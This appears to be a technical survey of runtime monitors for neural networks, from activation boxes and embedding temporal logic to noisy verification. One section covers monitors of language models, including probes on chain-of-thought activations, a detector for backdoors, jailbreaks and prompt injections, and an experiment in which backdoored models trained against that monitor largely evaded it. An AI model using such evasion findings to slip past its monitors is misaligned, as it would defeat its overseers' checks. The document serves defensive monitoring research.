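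### Boxes around mistakes

In the two-neuron example, Wu and colleagues also build a box around the two wrong vectors, $[0.29, 0.39] \times [0.28, 0.38]$. Their monitor has three answers:

- **Accept**, if the new vector lies only in a box of correct answers.
- **Uncertain**, if it lies both in a box of correct answers and in a box of wrong ones.
- **Reject**, in all other cases.

Both errors would be "uncertain" with the single large box for correct answers, but they are rejected with the two small boxes. If many answers are uncertain, the boxes may be too coarse, or this layer may not separate right from wrong answers.

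Wu and colleagues tested 480 such monitors on digits and on pictures of clothing, which the network had not trained on. The monitors rarely rejected a digit but missed many of the clothing pictures, and smaller clusters reduced the misses. Uncertain answers were rare and usually disappeared with smaller clusters, though Wu and colleagues caution that this may be only because some boxes had shrunk to a single vector. Cluster size mattered for some digits but made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9, so they recommend choosing it separately for each class.

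### Allowing for small changes in the input

A slight change in lighting can push an activation outside a tight box even when nothing unusual is in view. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, therefore replaces each training vector with ranges that cover the activations produced by any input change up to a limit $\Delta$. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, the training input is $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. The recorded activation is 0.7, but it could be as low as $2 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.4$ or as high as $2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.0$, so the box must cover 0.4 to 1.0. For deeper layers, the software carries the ranges forward layer by layer. An on/off monitor accepts either state for a neuron whose range includes both.

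Cheng proves that if the monitor raises an alarm for an input $x$, no training input $x'$ satisfies

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every coordinate } i.$$

For a camera image, a cloud cannot cause an alarm if it changes each pixel of a training image by at most $\Delta$. The guarantee only limits false alarms, so an input far from the training data may not raise an alarm.

In a laboratory test, a network planned a vehicle's path around a track from camera images. The new construction reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten frames a second, that would mean a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and adds that some monitors with no false alarms raised hardly any alarms.

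### Graded boxes on larger networks

These early tests used small networks and mostly simple images. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, applied boxes to larger image classifiers. A convolutional layer repeats each feature at every position in the image, so recording every activation would make the monitor sensitive to where an object stands. They instead record three numbers per feature: its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is on. They also replace the yes-or-no test with a score, the number of recorded values outside the box,

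$$s(x) = \min_{\text{boxes } b}\ \#\{\, i : \phi_i(x) < L_{b,i} \ \text{ or }\ \phi_i(x) > U_{b,i} \,\},$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th recorded value and $L_{b,i}$ and $U_{b,i}$ are the limits of box $b$. One version averages the scores over all classes, weighted by the network's confidence in each.

The table shows how well this version separated familiar images from two kinds of unfamiliar ones. Each percentage is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

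| Familiar images | Very different images: boxes | Best other method | Similar images: boxes | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 95.1% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 81.4% |

Boxes are therefore still competitive with newer methods. On two transformer networks, they separated unfamiliar images from similar, familiar ones better than any other method in the comparison. But they would work much less well for raising alarms than these percentages suggest. On ImageNet-1K, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of those unfamiliar images would also flag 66% of the familiar ones.

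Choosing a layer involves a trade-off. On CIFAR-100, adding earlier layers improved the detection of very different images but made similar ones harder to detect. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which similar images share.

### Prophecy's rules

Prophecy, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, derives rules from a network's activations, in the form "if these neurons have these values, then the network's answer is 5". It trains a decision tree to predict the answer by comparing one neuron at a time with a threshold (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, *Prophecy*, 2025). A path through the tree becomes a rule if all the training inputs that follow it have the same answer. The number of training inputs that satisfy a rule is its *support*.

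A separate command tries to prove the rule with the highest support for a chosen class, using Marabou, a solver that searches for a counterexample within given limits. Prophecy first limits the inputs and the layer's activations to boxes around the supporting training examples, so a proof covers only those boxes, not every input that satisfies the rule. If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy fixes the activations to those of one example, and finally fixes the input itself. The last attempt always succeeds because it concerns a single known input.

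For a digit classifier, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule uses a layer with ten neurons, apparently the scores for the ten digits. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to stay at or below 1,778.3. If these are the class scores, the rule already excludes eight of the nine alternatives, and Marabou only had to exclude the digit 9. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on the rest.

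These proofs show which answer the network gives but not whether it is correct, because the solver has no definition of what makes an image a 2. Of the test images that satisfied the rule for 2, 94.66% were correctly classified as 2. Rules that predict whether an answer is correct are supported only by data, not by proof.

Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules of this kind from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 images of cars and trucks and 263,168 activations per image. Both published rules were right about every training image they covered. On test images, the rule for predicting correct answers was right 66.99% of the time. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100, or 67.1%, correctly. The rule was therefore no better than assuming every answer was correct. A decision tree, like a linear probe, can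 fit this little data by chance.

Prophecy can apply its rules during operation and mark each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Using the stored tree instead of searching the list of rules reduced the time needed by about 70% on average for image models.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

For the on/off monitor with no margin, the counts per 10,000 digits show how loosely the two are connected.

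| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern | 9,197 | 37 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 684 | 82 |

The network was wrong about 11% of the images with unfamiliar patterns, compared with 0.4% of those with familiar ones. But almost a third of its errors were on images with familiar patterns.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish inputs that differ from the training data (*out of distribution*) from inputs the model cannot handle accurately (*out of model scope*). These categories differ because a network may generalise to a new kind of image or fail on an ordinary one. A third category covers inputs outside the conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as images taken during a landing in weather that the specification excludes. They apply these categories to a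 network that detects runways, and note that fewer methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist for object detectors than for image classifiers.

Some experiments make novelty and error seem more closely linked than they are. Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. A network that has only learned the digits 0 to 4 has to misclassify a 7, so in such a test it gets every unfamiliar image wrong. On the road, a detector may correctly recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat, even though the input is unfamiliar.

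An alarm is still useful because it marks an input for which the training data provide little reason to trust the network. A vehicle could respond by slowing down or relying on another sensor. But an engineer who needs to predict errors has to check how well the alarms match the network's actual errors on correctly labeled test data.

### Always inside the set

Over a whole run, the monitor checks the property

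$$\mathbf{G}\,(h \in S_c),$$

where $h$ is the current activation vector, $c$ is the predicted class and $S_c$ is the region for that class. This is the simplest kind of temporal property, "always $p$". Like any check that examines each frame by itself, the monitor cannot detect a fault that consists only in the order of the frames.

Suppose the two boxes from the two-neuron example belong to the class "pedestrian". Let $u = (0.15, 0.10)$, which lies in the first box, and $v = (0.75, 0.65)$, which lies in the second. Here are two invented runs in which the network classifies every frame as "pedestrian".

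| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run C | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Run D | $u$ | $v$ | $u$ | $v$ | $u$ | $v$ |

Both runs contain $u$ three times and $v$ three times, and the monitor accepts every frame. In run C, the activation changes once, as it might when a pedestrian steps out of the shade. In run D, it changes with every frame, which would be strange for someone walking steadily towards the car. A rule that the activation must not return to the first box after reaching the second would accept run C and reject run D in frame 3. Tighter boxes could not separate the runs, because any set that contains both $u$ and $v$ accepts both runs.

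Henzinger and colleagues suggest that if the vectors move towards the edge of a region over several frames, the network's label may be about to change.

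## Temporal properties of embeddings, activations and confidence

To tell run C from run D, a monitor has to follow the activation from one step to the next. It can evaluate a temporal formula on the sequence, which requires someone to define a violation in advance, or it can learn from labelled examples which sequences tend to accompany a failure.

### Internal activations and separate encoders

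A monitor can compute the vector itself by running its own encoder, such as a publicly available image model, on a copy of the input. This requires no access to the monitored network, so that network can be a closed product, but the monitor needs enough computing power to run a second network at every step.

The choice between a separate encoder and the detector's own activations also determines which faults the monitor can detect. If the detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, a separate encoder may place the image near other images of cyclists, which would expose the error. But the encoder's output depends only on the image, so it stays the same if a faulty update damages the detector's weights. The detector's activations would change, but reading them requires hooks or observation points. Using them also ties the monitor to one version of the network, because retraining can change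 what each coordinate means.

For a language model, a separate encoder can represent what the text says. The model's activations may contain information that the text leaves out.

### Propositions defined by reference images

*Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) had already proposed embeddings as a way to specify behaviour. In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), Kapoor and colleagues define each atomic proposition by distance from reference images. For the proposition "the gripper is not holding the object", an engineer supplies one or more images of an empty gripper. The encoder converts them into a set $Z$ of target vectors. For the current embedding $z$, the monitor computes

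$$\delta(z) = \min_{g \in Z} d(z, g),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two vectors. The proposition holds if $\delta(z) \le \epsilon$, so one sufficiently similar target is enough. Using the maximum instead would require the image to resemble every target.

The proposition therefore holds inside a group of balls around the targets, whereas the monitors in the previous section used boxes around training vectors. The engineer chooses the targets for their meaning, so the proposition has a name from the start, but whether the balls match that name depends on the encoder. The distance measure also has to suit the encoder. Kapoor and colleagues recommend cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, for encoders trained to place matching items together, and straight-line distance for encoders trained to reconstruct their input.

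ETL formulas combine these propositions with the operators of LTL, except "next". ETL also has no time bounds, so it cannot express the three-frame deadline in the pedestrian rule.

ETL also has a robustness version, in which each proposition's margin is $\epsilon - \delta(z)$. Kapoor and colleagues give an example with the rule "the gripper never holds the object" and a threshold of 0.409.

| Frame | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
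|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Margin | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |

The gripper grasps the object in frame 15, and the negative margin marks the violation.

At each step, the monitor outputs +1 or −1 according to the robustness of the run so far, as if the run had just ended. Under the rule "the robot eventually reaches the goal", it therefore outputs −1 at the start of every journey, and an operator who treated every −1 as an alarm would get an alarm each time.

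### Choosing the distance threshold

To set $\epsilon$, Kapoor and colleagues use recorded runs in which every frame has a correct label. They try each distance in the recordings as a threshold and keep the one with the highest F1. They also offer a threshold based on conformal prediction, which the next section explains. This threshold is meant to include, in a stated share of new runs, every frame where the proposition is true.

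A wider threshold misses fewer frames where the proposition is true but accepts more where it is false. This is cautious for "the car is near the obstacle", since a missed frame could hide a danger. It is not cautious for "the car has reached the goal", because the monitor may accept a run that stopped short. In a test with a simulated car, the conformal threshold for reaching a goal raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

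### ETL in simulation

The simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. Kapoor and colleagues recorded 100 runs and used 40 to set thresholds and 60 for testing. The encoder came from a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change. The F1 score was 0.85 for the goal proposition and 0.80 for the obstacle proposition.

The monitor correctly identified whether the car was at the goal in 98.6% of frames. A monitor that always output "no" would have been correct in about 95%, because the published precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames. The combined rule "reach the goal and avoid the obstacle" has the same scores as the goal alone, which suggests that the scores measure a single proposition rather than the whole formula. For the rule "reach A, then B", the monitor was right about every run.

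Kapoor and colleagues then tested ETL on simulated robot arms that stack blocks, sort them by colour, or pick up an object and place it elsewhere. They compared it with two methods that learn what successful runs look like and flag unfamiliar frames. PCA-kmeans measures an embedding's distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings from successful runs, and logpZO estimates how probable an embedding is. The table gives F1 scores.

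| Method | Stacking | Sorting | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETL, best F1 threshold | 0.897 | 0.593 | 0.961 | 0.817 |
| ETL, conformal threshold | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.923 | 0.789 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.852 | 0.585 | 0.815 | 0.751 |
| logpZO | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.992 | 0.790 |

ETL's lead over logpZO is small and disappears when the conformal threshold is used. Its main advantage over these methods is that it can check the order of events. In the pick-and-place task, it correctly identified the grasp as coming before the placement in all 24 test runs.

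### ETL on recordings of real robots

Kapoor and colleagues ran a more realistic test on DROID, a collection of recorded robot demonstrations. Their encoder, taken from a video model trained on DROID, separated the phases of a task better than a general-purpose image encoder. On five recordings with two to four phases each, ETL had an average F1 of 0.813 and ordered the phases correctly in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model given the same frames, had an F1 of 0.390 and ordered the phases correctly in two. It has 2 billion parameters and was released in 2024, so it does not represent current models well.

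A further test used 25 recordings of a robot grasping an object and later releasing it, 10 of them to set thresholds. The proposition "holding" had an F1 score of 0.666, but "released" had only 0.258, with 100% recall and 16.2% precision, and matched the ground truth in 16.3% of frames. A monitor that reported "released" in nearly every frame would produce the same figures. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release.

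The paper also reports that the monitor identified the correct order in every recording. But the evaluation used only recordings that contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always reported this order would also have scored 100%.

Part of this problem lies in how the work is divided between the encoder and the formula. The correct labels define "released" as an open gripper that held something earlier. A single image cannot show what happened earlier, but a past-time formula can express it:

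$$\textit{open} \land \mathbf{O}\,\textit{holding}.$$

The encoder would then only have to distinguish an open gripper from a closed one.

These experiments test whether embeddings can track events in a scene. They provide less evidence about monitoring neural networks, because a conventional controller steered the simulated car and the DROID recordings are demonstrations. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot readily interpret a distance in embedding space and that the monitor fails when the encoder gives similar vectors to different situations.

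### Rules that change after training

ETL needs new reference images and a new threshold for each new proposition. Hoxha and colleagues look for an encoder that can be used with many formulas without further training. They train it to estimate seven named margins, such as the clearance in front of a robot, from images. They then evaluate past-time STL formulas on the estimates. The specifications are formal, as in ETL, but their values have physical meanings.

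Their *rolling* monitor estimates the seven current margins and stores them. To check "the front has stayed clear for the last 16 steps", it takes the minimum of the current estimate and the previous 16, so one bad estimate can spoil the result. Their *semantic-basis* monitor instead estimates the minimum and maximum of each margin over five fixed windows, which gives

$$7 \times 2 \times 5 = 70 \text{ values.}$$

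The monitor can then evaluate any combination of these statements with "and" and "or". Hoxha and colleagues prove that no less informative set of values would be enough, provided that the calculation of the verdict from the values never magnifies an error and its result never falls when a value rises. The encoder has a harder task, since it must estimate a minimum over 17 steps from four recent images, but the errors no longer accumulate as the window grows.

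Both monitors subtract an allowance for estimation errors and classify a step as safe only if the result is still positive. The table shows how often they classified front clearance as safe, which it was at nearly every step. One test simulated a pedestrian crossing, and the other used traffic recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company.

| Test and window | Rolling | Semantic basis |
|---|---|---|
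| Crossing, last step | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Crossing, last 16 steps | 60.0% | 87.4% |
| Waymo, last step | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Waymo, last 16 steps | 74.4% | 85.5% |

For one of the safety-critical properties in the Waymo recordings, 96% of the steps were safe. When the semantic-basis monitor declared a step safe, it was right 98.5% of the time, but it declared 31.9% of the unsafe steps safe. Because unsafe steps are rare, errors on them barely affect an average over all steps.

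The method assumes that engineers know the true physical state in the training and calibration runs, and that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Monitoring a property about an eighth quantity would require further training. The Waymo test used simple overhead images that Hoxha and colleagues drew from the recorded positions of the vehicles, so it avoided the difficulties of real camera images.

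### A probe at every token

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness of the chain of thought did not match that of the final response in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They therefore monitor the model's activations while it writes the chain of thought to predict whether the response will be harmful.

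Their method has four steps:

1. At every token, small non-linear networks transform the activations of several layers.
2. For each coordinate of the transformed vectors, the software keeps the largest value so far (*max pooling*).
3. A classifier converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The sequence of these numbers is the *probe trajectory*.
4. A second classifier reads features of the trajectory, such as its final value, its slope, its variance and how often it crosses its own mean.

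The monitor has no temporal formula. It learns from labelled examples which features accompany harmful responses.

The pooling in step 2 was essential. Without it, the reading changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, more than a quarter of its range. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested how well each version separated harmful from harmless responses in seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. AUROC averaged 72.0% for readings of the last token alone, 92.5% with max pooling, and 91.3% with averaging over all tokens so far. Other language models that judged the written chain of thought scored between 66.0% and 87.8%.

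The paper's conclusions about pooling have changed. In the abstract on the ICML 2026 website, Chrabąszcz and colleagues covered four models and reported near-random results for average pooling. In the revised paper, average pooling does almost as well as max pooling. Single-token readings are weak in both versions.

These scores use only one pooled reading for the whole text. The trajectory features helped most where that reading performed poorly. The pooled reading scored below 70% in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and the features raised those scores by an average of 21.7 percentage points. For Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis dataset, the pooled reading scored 30.7%, so it tended to rank harmless responses above harmful ones. Reversing the ranking would have given 69.3%, but a trajectory classifier trained on a different dataset scored 80.2%, so the sequence contained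 additional information. Training the classifier on Aegis examples raised the score to 93.3%.

The evidence that trajectories help is weaker for harmful responses that follow a harmless-looking chain of thought. With thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless cases, the single reading and the trajectory classifier each caught about 40% of mismatched cases. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another language model labelled the responses for harmfulness, so some apparent errors may be labelling errors.

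Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tried to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems. Within one dataset, trajectory features improved the score by 6.3 points on types of problem that the classifier had not trained on. For the five Qwen and Llama models, the features gave no gain when the classifier was trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. The most useful features for predicting harmful responses described where the trajectory ended, while those for mathematical errors described how erratically it moved. For mathematical errors, the first 5% of the chain of thought was almost as informative as the whole.

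### From layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, follow a vector through the network's layers instead of through time. Their monitor (LCF) runs once, after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ of the prompt's last token at each layer $\ell$ and computes the change to the next layer, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. It then scores how unusual the change is:

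$$s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|.$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over 200 harmless prompts. Dividing by $\sigma_\ell$ gives more weight to coordinates that normally vary little. LCF combines the scores from all layers into one number, accounting for how the scores usually vary together, and blocks the prompt if this number exceeds a threshold.

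LCF combines the layer scores into a learned statistic, which can flag an unusual combination of scores even if no single score is unusual on its own. A temporal formula could instead treat the layers as steps and require every score to stay below a limit, but LCF does not evaluate such a rule.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, against three kinds of attack:

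- **Backdoors**, where someone has trained the model to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. On average, 0.9% of these prompts got past LCF with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% with Gemma-2-9B. The published averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are 4.2% and 1.3%, but each leaves out one backdoor that also affected harmless prompts. Including it raises them to 9.4% and 6.8%.
- **Jailbreaks**, prompts designed to overcome a model's safety training. LCF caught 92 to 100% of one common type and 62 to 100% of two others.
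- **Prompt injections**, instructions hidden in material that the model processes, such as an email. LCF caught all of those written as ordinary text. For malicious code hidden among other code, it caught between 43% and 100%, depending on the model.

LCF adds less than 0.1% to the running time, but it raises many false alarms. In the backdoor tests, it blocked 12.5 to 15.7% of harmless prompts, although Min and colleagues had aimed for 10%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a 15% false alarm rate would block about 150 harmless prompts for each attack. The 200 calibration prompts also have to match the model's actual use. Calibrating on general instructions did not work for emails or questions about code.

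Jailbreaks had their largest effect in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers, and most backdoors in later layers. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it supports reading all the layers. LCF stops before the first token of the reply, so no layer's score measures what a prompt does after that point.

### Formulas learned from confidence

In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) divide a model's answer into steps, such as sentences, and average the output probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens in each step. They then evaluate STL formulas on the resulting confidence signal $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$.

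A search program derives the formulas from data. It starts with simple patterns, such as "confidence stays above $\mu$ from step $a$ to step $b$", and chooses the values of $\mu$, $a$ and $b$ that best separate correct answers from wrong ones. It then combines the most useful patterns into longer formulas, some describing correct answers and others describing wrong ones. The system converts each formula's robustness into a probability that the answer is correct, and averages these probabilities.

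Mao and colleagues found that the patterns for wrong answers were more alike across four sets of questions than those for correct answers. The best thresholds varied considerably between questions, so in the final version a separate network sets the thresholds and time bounds for each question, using the question's text and a summary of the confidence signal.

The main measure of the results is *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probability of being correct and the actual share of correct answers. The table gives this error for CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect.

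| Model | Average token probability | Fixed formulas | Adapted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.200 | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.127 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.402 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

A system with low calibration error may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, assigning every answer a probability of 60% gives zero calibration error but doesn't distinguish between answers. Mao and colleagues report an AUROC of only about 0.61 in their test of how many formulas to use, which means a correct answer would score higher than a wrong one about 61% of the time. On mathematics questions, a method that reads hidden activations had about half the calibration error of their method for Qwen3 and Gemma.

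This system evaluates formal temporal formulas, each describing the signals of either correct or wrong answers in the training data. Satisfying a formula shows only that the signal resembles those it describes, so the formulas are not requirements. Because the thresholds depend partly on the signal itself, the exact rule can't be known until the model has answered.

| Monitor | What it follows | Where that comes from | One step | How it decides |
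|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETL | Distance from reference images | The system's encoder or a separate one | An image | A formula that an engineer writes |
| Hoxha and colleagues | Estimated physical margins | A separate encoder | An image | A formula that an engineer writes |
| Probe trajectories | A probe's reading | The model's activations | A token | A classifier that learns from features |
| LCF | Change between layers | The model's activations | A layer | A statistical threshold |
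| Mao and colleagues | Average token probability | The model's output | A reasoning step | Formulas that a program learns |

### A formula over a probe

An engineer could also write a formula about a probe's reading. Suppose a probe estimates whether a model is preparing a harmful response, and $p$ is its reading at each token. The rule "if the probe exceeds 0.9, it falls below 0.5 within 20 tokens" is

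$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(p > 0.9 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[1,20]}\,(p < 0.5)\big).$$

This property has the same form as the pedestrian rule. A monitor with 22 states can check it, and a violation becomes final 20 tokens after the reading that started the count. The verdict is exact for the sequence of readings, but it supports conclusions about the model's behaviour only if several other conditions hold.

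The reading must be stable enough for a fall to mean something. With a single-token probe, whose readings jump by an average of 0.26, a fall from 0.9 to below 0.5 may be noise. If each reading had a 10% chance of falling below 0.5 by accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such fall within 20 tokens would be

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The model would then usually satisfy the rule regardless of what it was preparing to write. Max pooling makes the reading steadier, but the pooled vector keeps the largest values from earlier tokens, so the reading may stay high after the model's planned output has changed. The same formula can give opposite verdicts with the two kinds of pooling, so an engineer has to test it with the one in use.

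The thresholds also need evidence, because a reading of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm unless someone has checked this on labelled runs. With max pooling, the median score for harmful responses in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests was 0.80, so at least half of those responses ended with a score too low to trigger the rule. False triggers also become more likely as answers get longer. If each reading in harmless text had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding 0.9, about 63% of harmless 1,000-token answers would contain at least one false trigger.

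These checks have to use text similar to what the model will process in deployment. Gemma-4-12B's probe scored 86.2% on one collection of prompts and 30.7% on another, so a formula tuned on the first could give misleading results on the second.

Even a reliable probe leaves open what the change in its reading means. A fall could mean that the model has abandoned a harmful plan, or merely that it has moved on to formatting the answer. To find out, the engineer would fix the formula, run it on new examples and have people judge the responses without seeing the verdicts. Suppose that 1% of responses are harmful, and that the rule is violated in 80% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. The share of violations that indicate a harmful response is then

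$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14.$$

The rule should also do better than a simple threshold on the final reading. The end of the trajectory was among the most informative features for harmful responses, so the 20-token deadline might add nothing. To claim that the activations behind the reading cause the behaviour, the engineer would also need to change those activations and observe whether the response changes.

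Finally, evidence from ordinary runs may not hold if someone trains the model to evade the monitor. Min and colleagues tested this by adding LCF's score to the training objective of three backdoors in Llama-3-8B. LCF had previously missed none of the prompts, and mild pressure did not change that. Under the strongest pressure, it missed 4.0% of the prompts for one backdoor, 16.5% for another and 76.5% for the third.

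## Verdicts when observations are noisy or must be predicted

A temporal formula combines many labels into one verdict, so a labelling function that rarely errs on a single step can still cause wrong verdicts on most long runs. The correctness proof for TRAC assumes error-free labels. A monitor that must warn of a violation before it happens has a related problem, because it uses predictions in place of future observations, and those predictions can also be wrong.

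### How label errors accumulate

Suppose the rule is "always $p$" and $p$ holds throughout the run. If the labelling function has an independent 0.1% chance of mislabelling $p$ as false at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$, the same as for the probe's false triggers in the previous section.

At ten frames a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. The verdict "violated" is final, so correct labels in later frames cannot withdraw it.

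Bringing this chance down to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent test steps with no false alarms. That many frames would fill more than eight hours of labelled video, but the test would need far more footage because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent tests.

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after three bad labels in a row. If each label is wrong with probability 0.001 and errors are independent, any three consecutive labels are all wrong with probability $0.001^3$, or one in a billion. A run of 1,000 frames contains 998 such triples, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a million.

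But errors often last for several frames, for example while a reflection on a wet road stays in view. Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but each error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. Bursts of errors then last ten frames on average, and 81% last at least three.

| Chance of a false alarm in 1,000 frames | One bad label is enough | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 63% | 0.0001% |
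| Errors in bursts | 10% | 8% |

Bursts make the first false alarm less likely, because the same number of errors falls into fewer episodes. They also remove almost all the benefit of waiting for several bad labels in a row. To ignore 99% of these bursts, the monitor would have to wait for 45 consecutive bad labels, or 4.5 seconds.

Waiting also weakens the rule, because the monitor checks only that $p$ holds at least once in every three consecutive steps. It therefore misses any real violation that lasts one or two steps.

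How much a labeling error matters depends on where the label appears in the formula. Suppose the pedestrian rule is about real pedestrians, and the detector and the control software supply the labels. If the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty street, it starts a deadline that the car has no reason to meet. At a rate of 0.1% per frame, this error causes a false violation in about 63% of 1,000-frame runs. A false label for the braking request can hide a real violation only if it occurs within the three frames of the deadline. At the same rate, the chance of this is about 0.3%. The detector therefore needs a much lower error rate than the braking label, at least to avoid wrong verdicts of this kind.

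Even if label errors are correlated, the chance of at least one error among $n$ labels, each with an error rate of $\epsilon$, is at most $n\epsilon$. This bound is useful when a verdict depends on a few labels, but not when it depends on thousands.

### When one false positive confirms a formula

Under "eventually", labelling errors can instead make the monitor declare a rule satisfied when it has not been. Suppose the rule is "the car eventually stops" and the car keeps driving for 1,000 frames. If the labelling function has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a stop in each frame, the monitor has a 63% chance of declaring the rule satisfied. That verdict is also final, so the monitor may switch off while the car is still moving.

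Missed stops do much less harm. If a car stands still for 50 frames, the labelling function has 50 chances to detect the stop. Even if it had an independent 50% chance of missing the stop in each frame, it would almost certainly detect it in at least one.

Whether a lenient threshold is cautious depends on the rule, as with ETL's distance thresholds. If $p$ appears under both operators in one formula, no single threshold is cautious in both places, but the engineer can define a strict and a lenient version of the proposition.

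### A limit on the number of errors

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, work out which verdicts remain certain when noise can alter the trace in known ways. Their framework has no error probabilities. It describes noise as four kinds of change, which can be combined and repeated:

- **Stutter** repeats a step.
- **Loss** removes a step without leaving a gap.
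- **Reordering** swaps two neighbouring steps.
- **Corruption** replaces the contents of a step with any other contents.

The logic EDMon adds three kinds of operator to LTL, for the possible effects of noise, for the arrival of another observation, and for what the trace so far determines. The verdicts are the usual satisfied, violated and undecided.

If corruption has changed at most $l$ steps of a trace and the received trace contains an event $k + l$ times, the event certainly happened at least $k$ times. Ferguson and colleagues prove that no weaker LTL condition on the received trace would be enough. For example, with at most two corrupted frames, "the car eventually stops" is certain after three frames labelled as a stop, and "always $p$" is certainly violated after three frames without $p$, whether or not the frames are consecutive.

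A measured error rate gives the chance that a run exceeds a limit of $l$ errors, but it doesn't guarantee that limit. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, a monitor that waits for the fifth bad label would raise a false alarm in about 0.4% of 1,000-step runs, compared with 63% for a monitor that reacts to the first. Longer runs need a higher limit, because an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames and about 36 errors. Errors may also cluster, and a single burst of ten bad frames would exceed a limit of four.

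A verdict is *trustworthy* under a kind of noise if, whenever the received trace leads to that verdict, the original trace would have led to it too. A formula is *immune* if the noise never changes its verdict. Ferguson and colleagues express both ideas in EDMon and prove that a formula is immune exactly when all three verdicts are trustworthy. The table applies these definitions to three formulas.

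| Noise | Always $p$ | Eventually $p$ | Pedestrian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutter | Immune | Immune | "Violated" may be wrong |
| Loss | "Violated" is trustworthy | "Satisfied" is trustworthy | "Violated" may be wrong |
| Reordering | Immune | Immune | "Violated" may be wrong |
| Corruption | "Violated" may be wrong | "Satisfied" may be wrong | "Violated" may be wrong |

Losing a step cannot create a frame without $p$, so a violation of "always $p$" in the received trace is real, though a lost step can hide a violation. The pedestrian rule is fragile because it depends on the exact positions of frames in the trace. Swapping frames 5 and 6 turns run A, which brakes in time, into run B, which does not.

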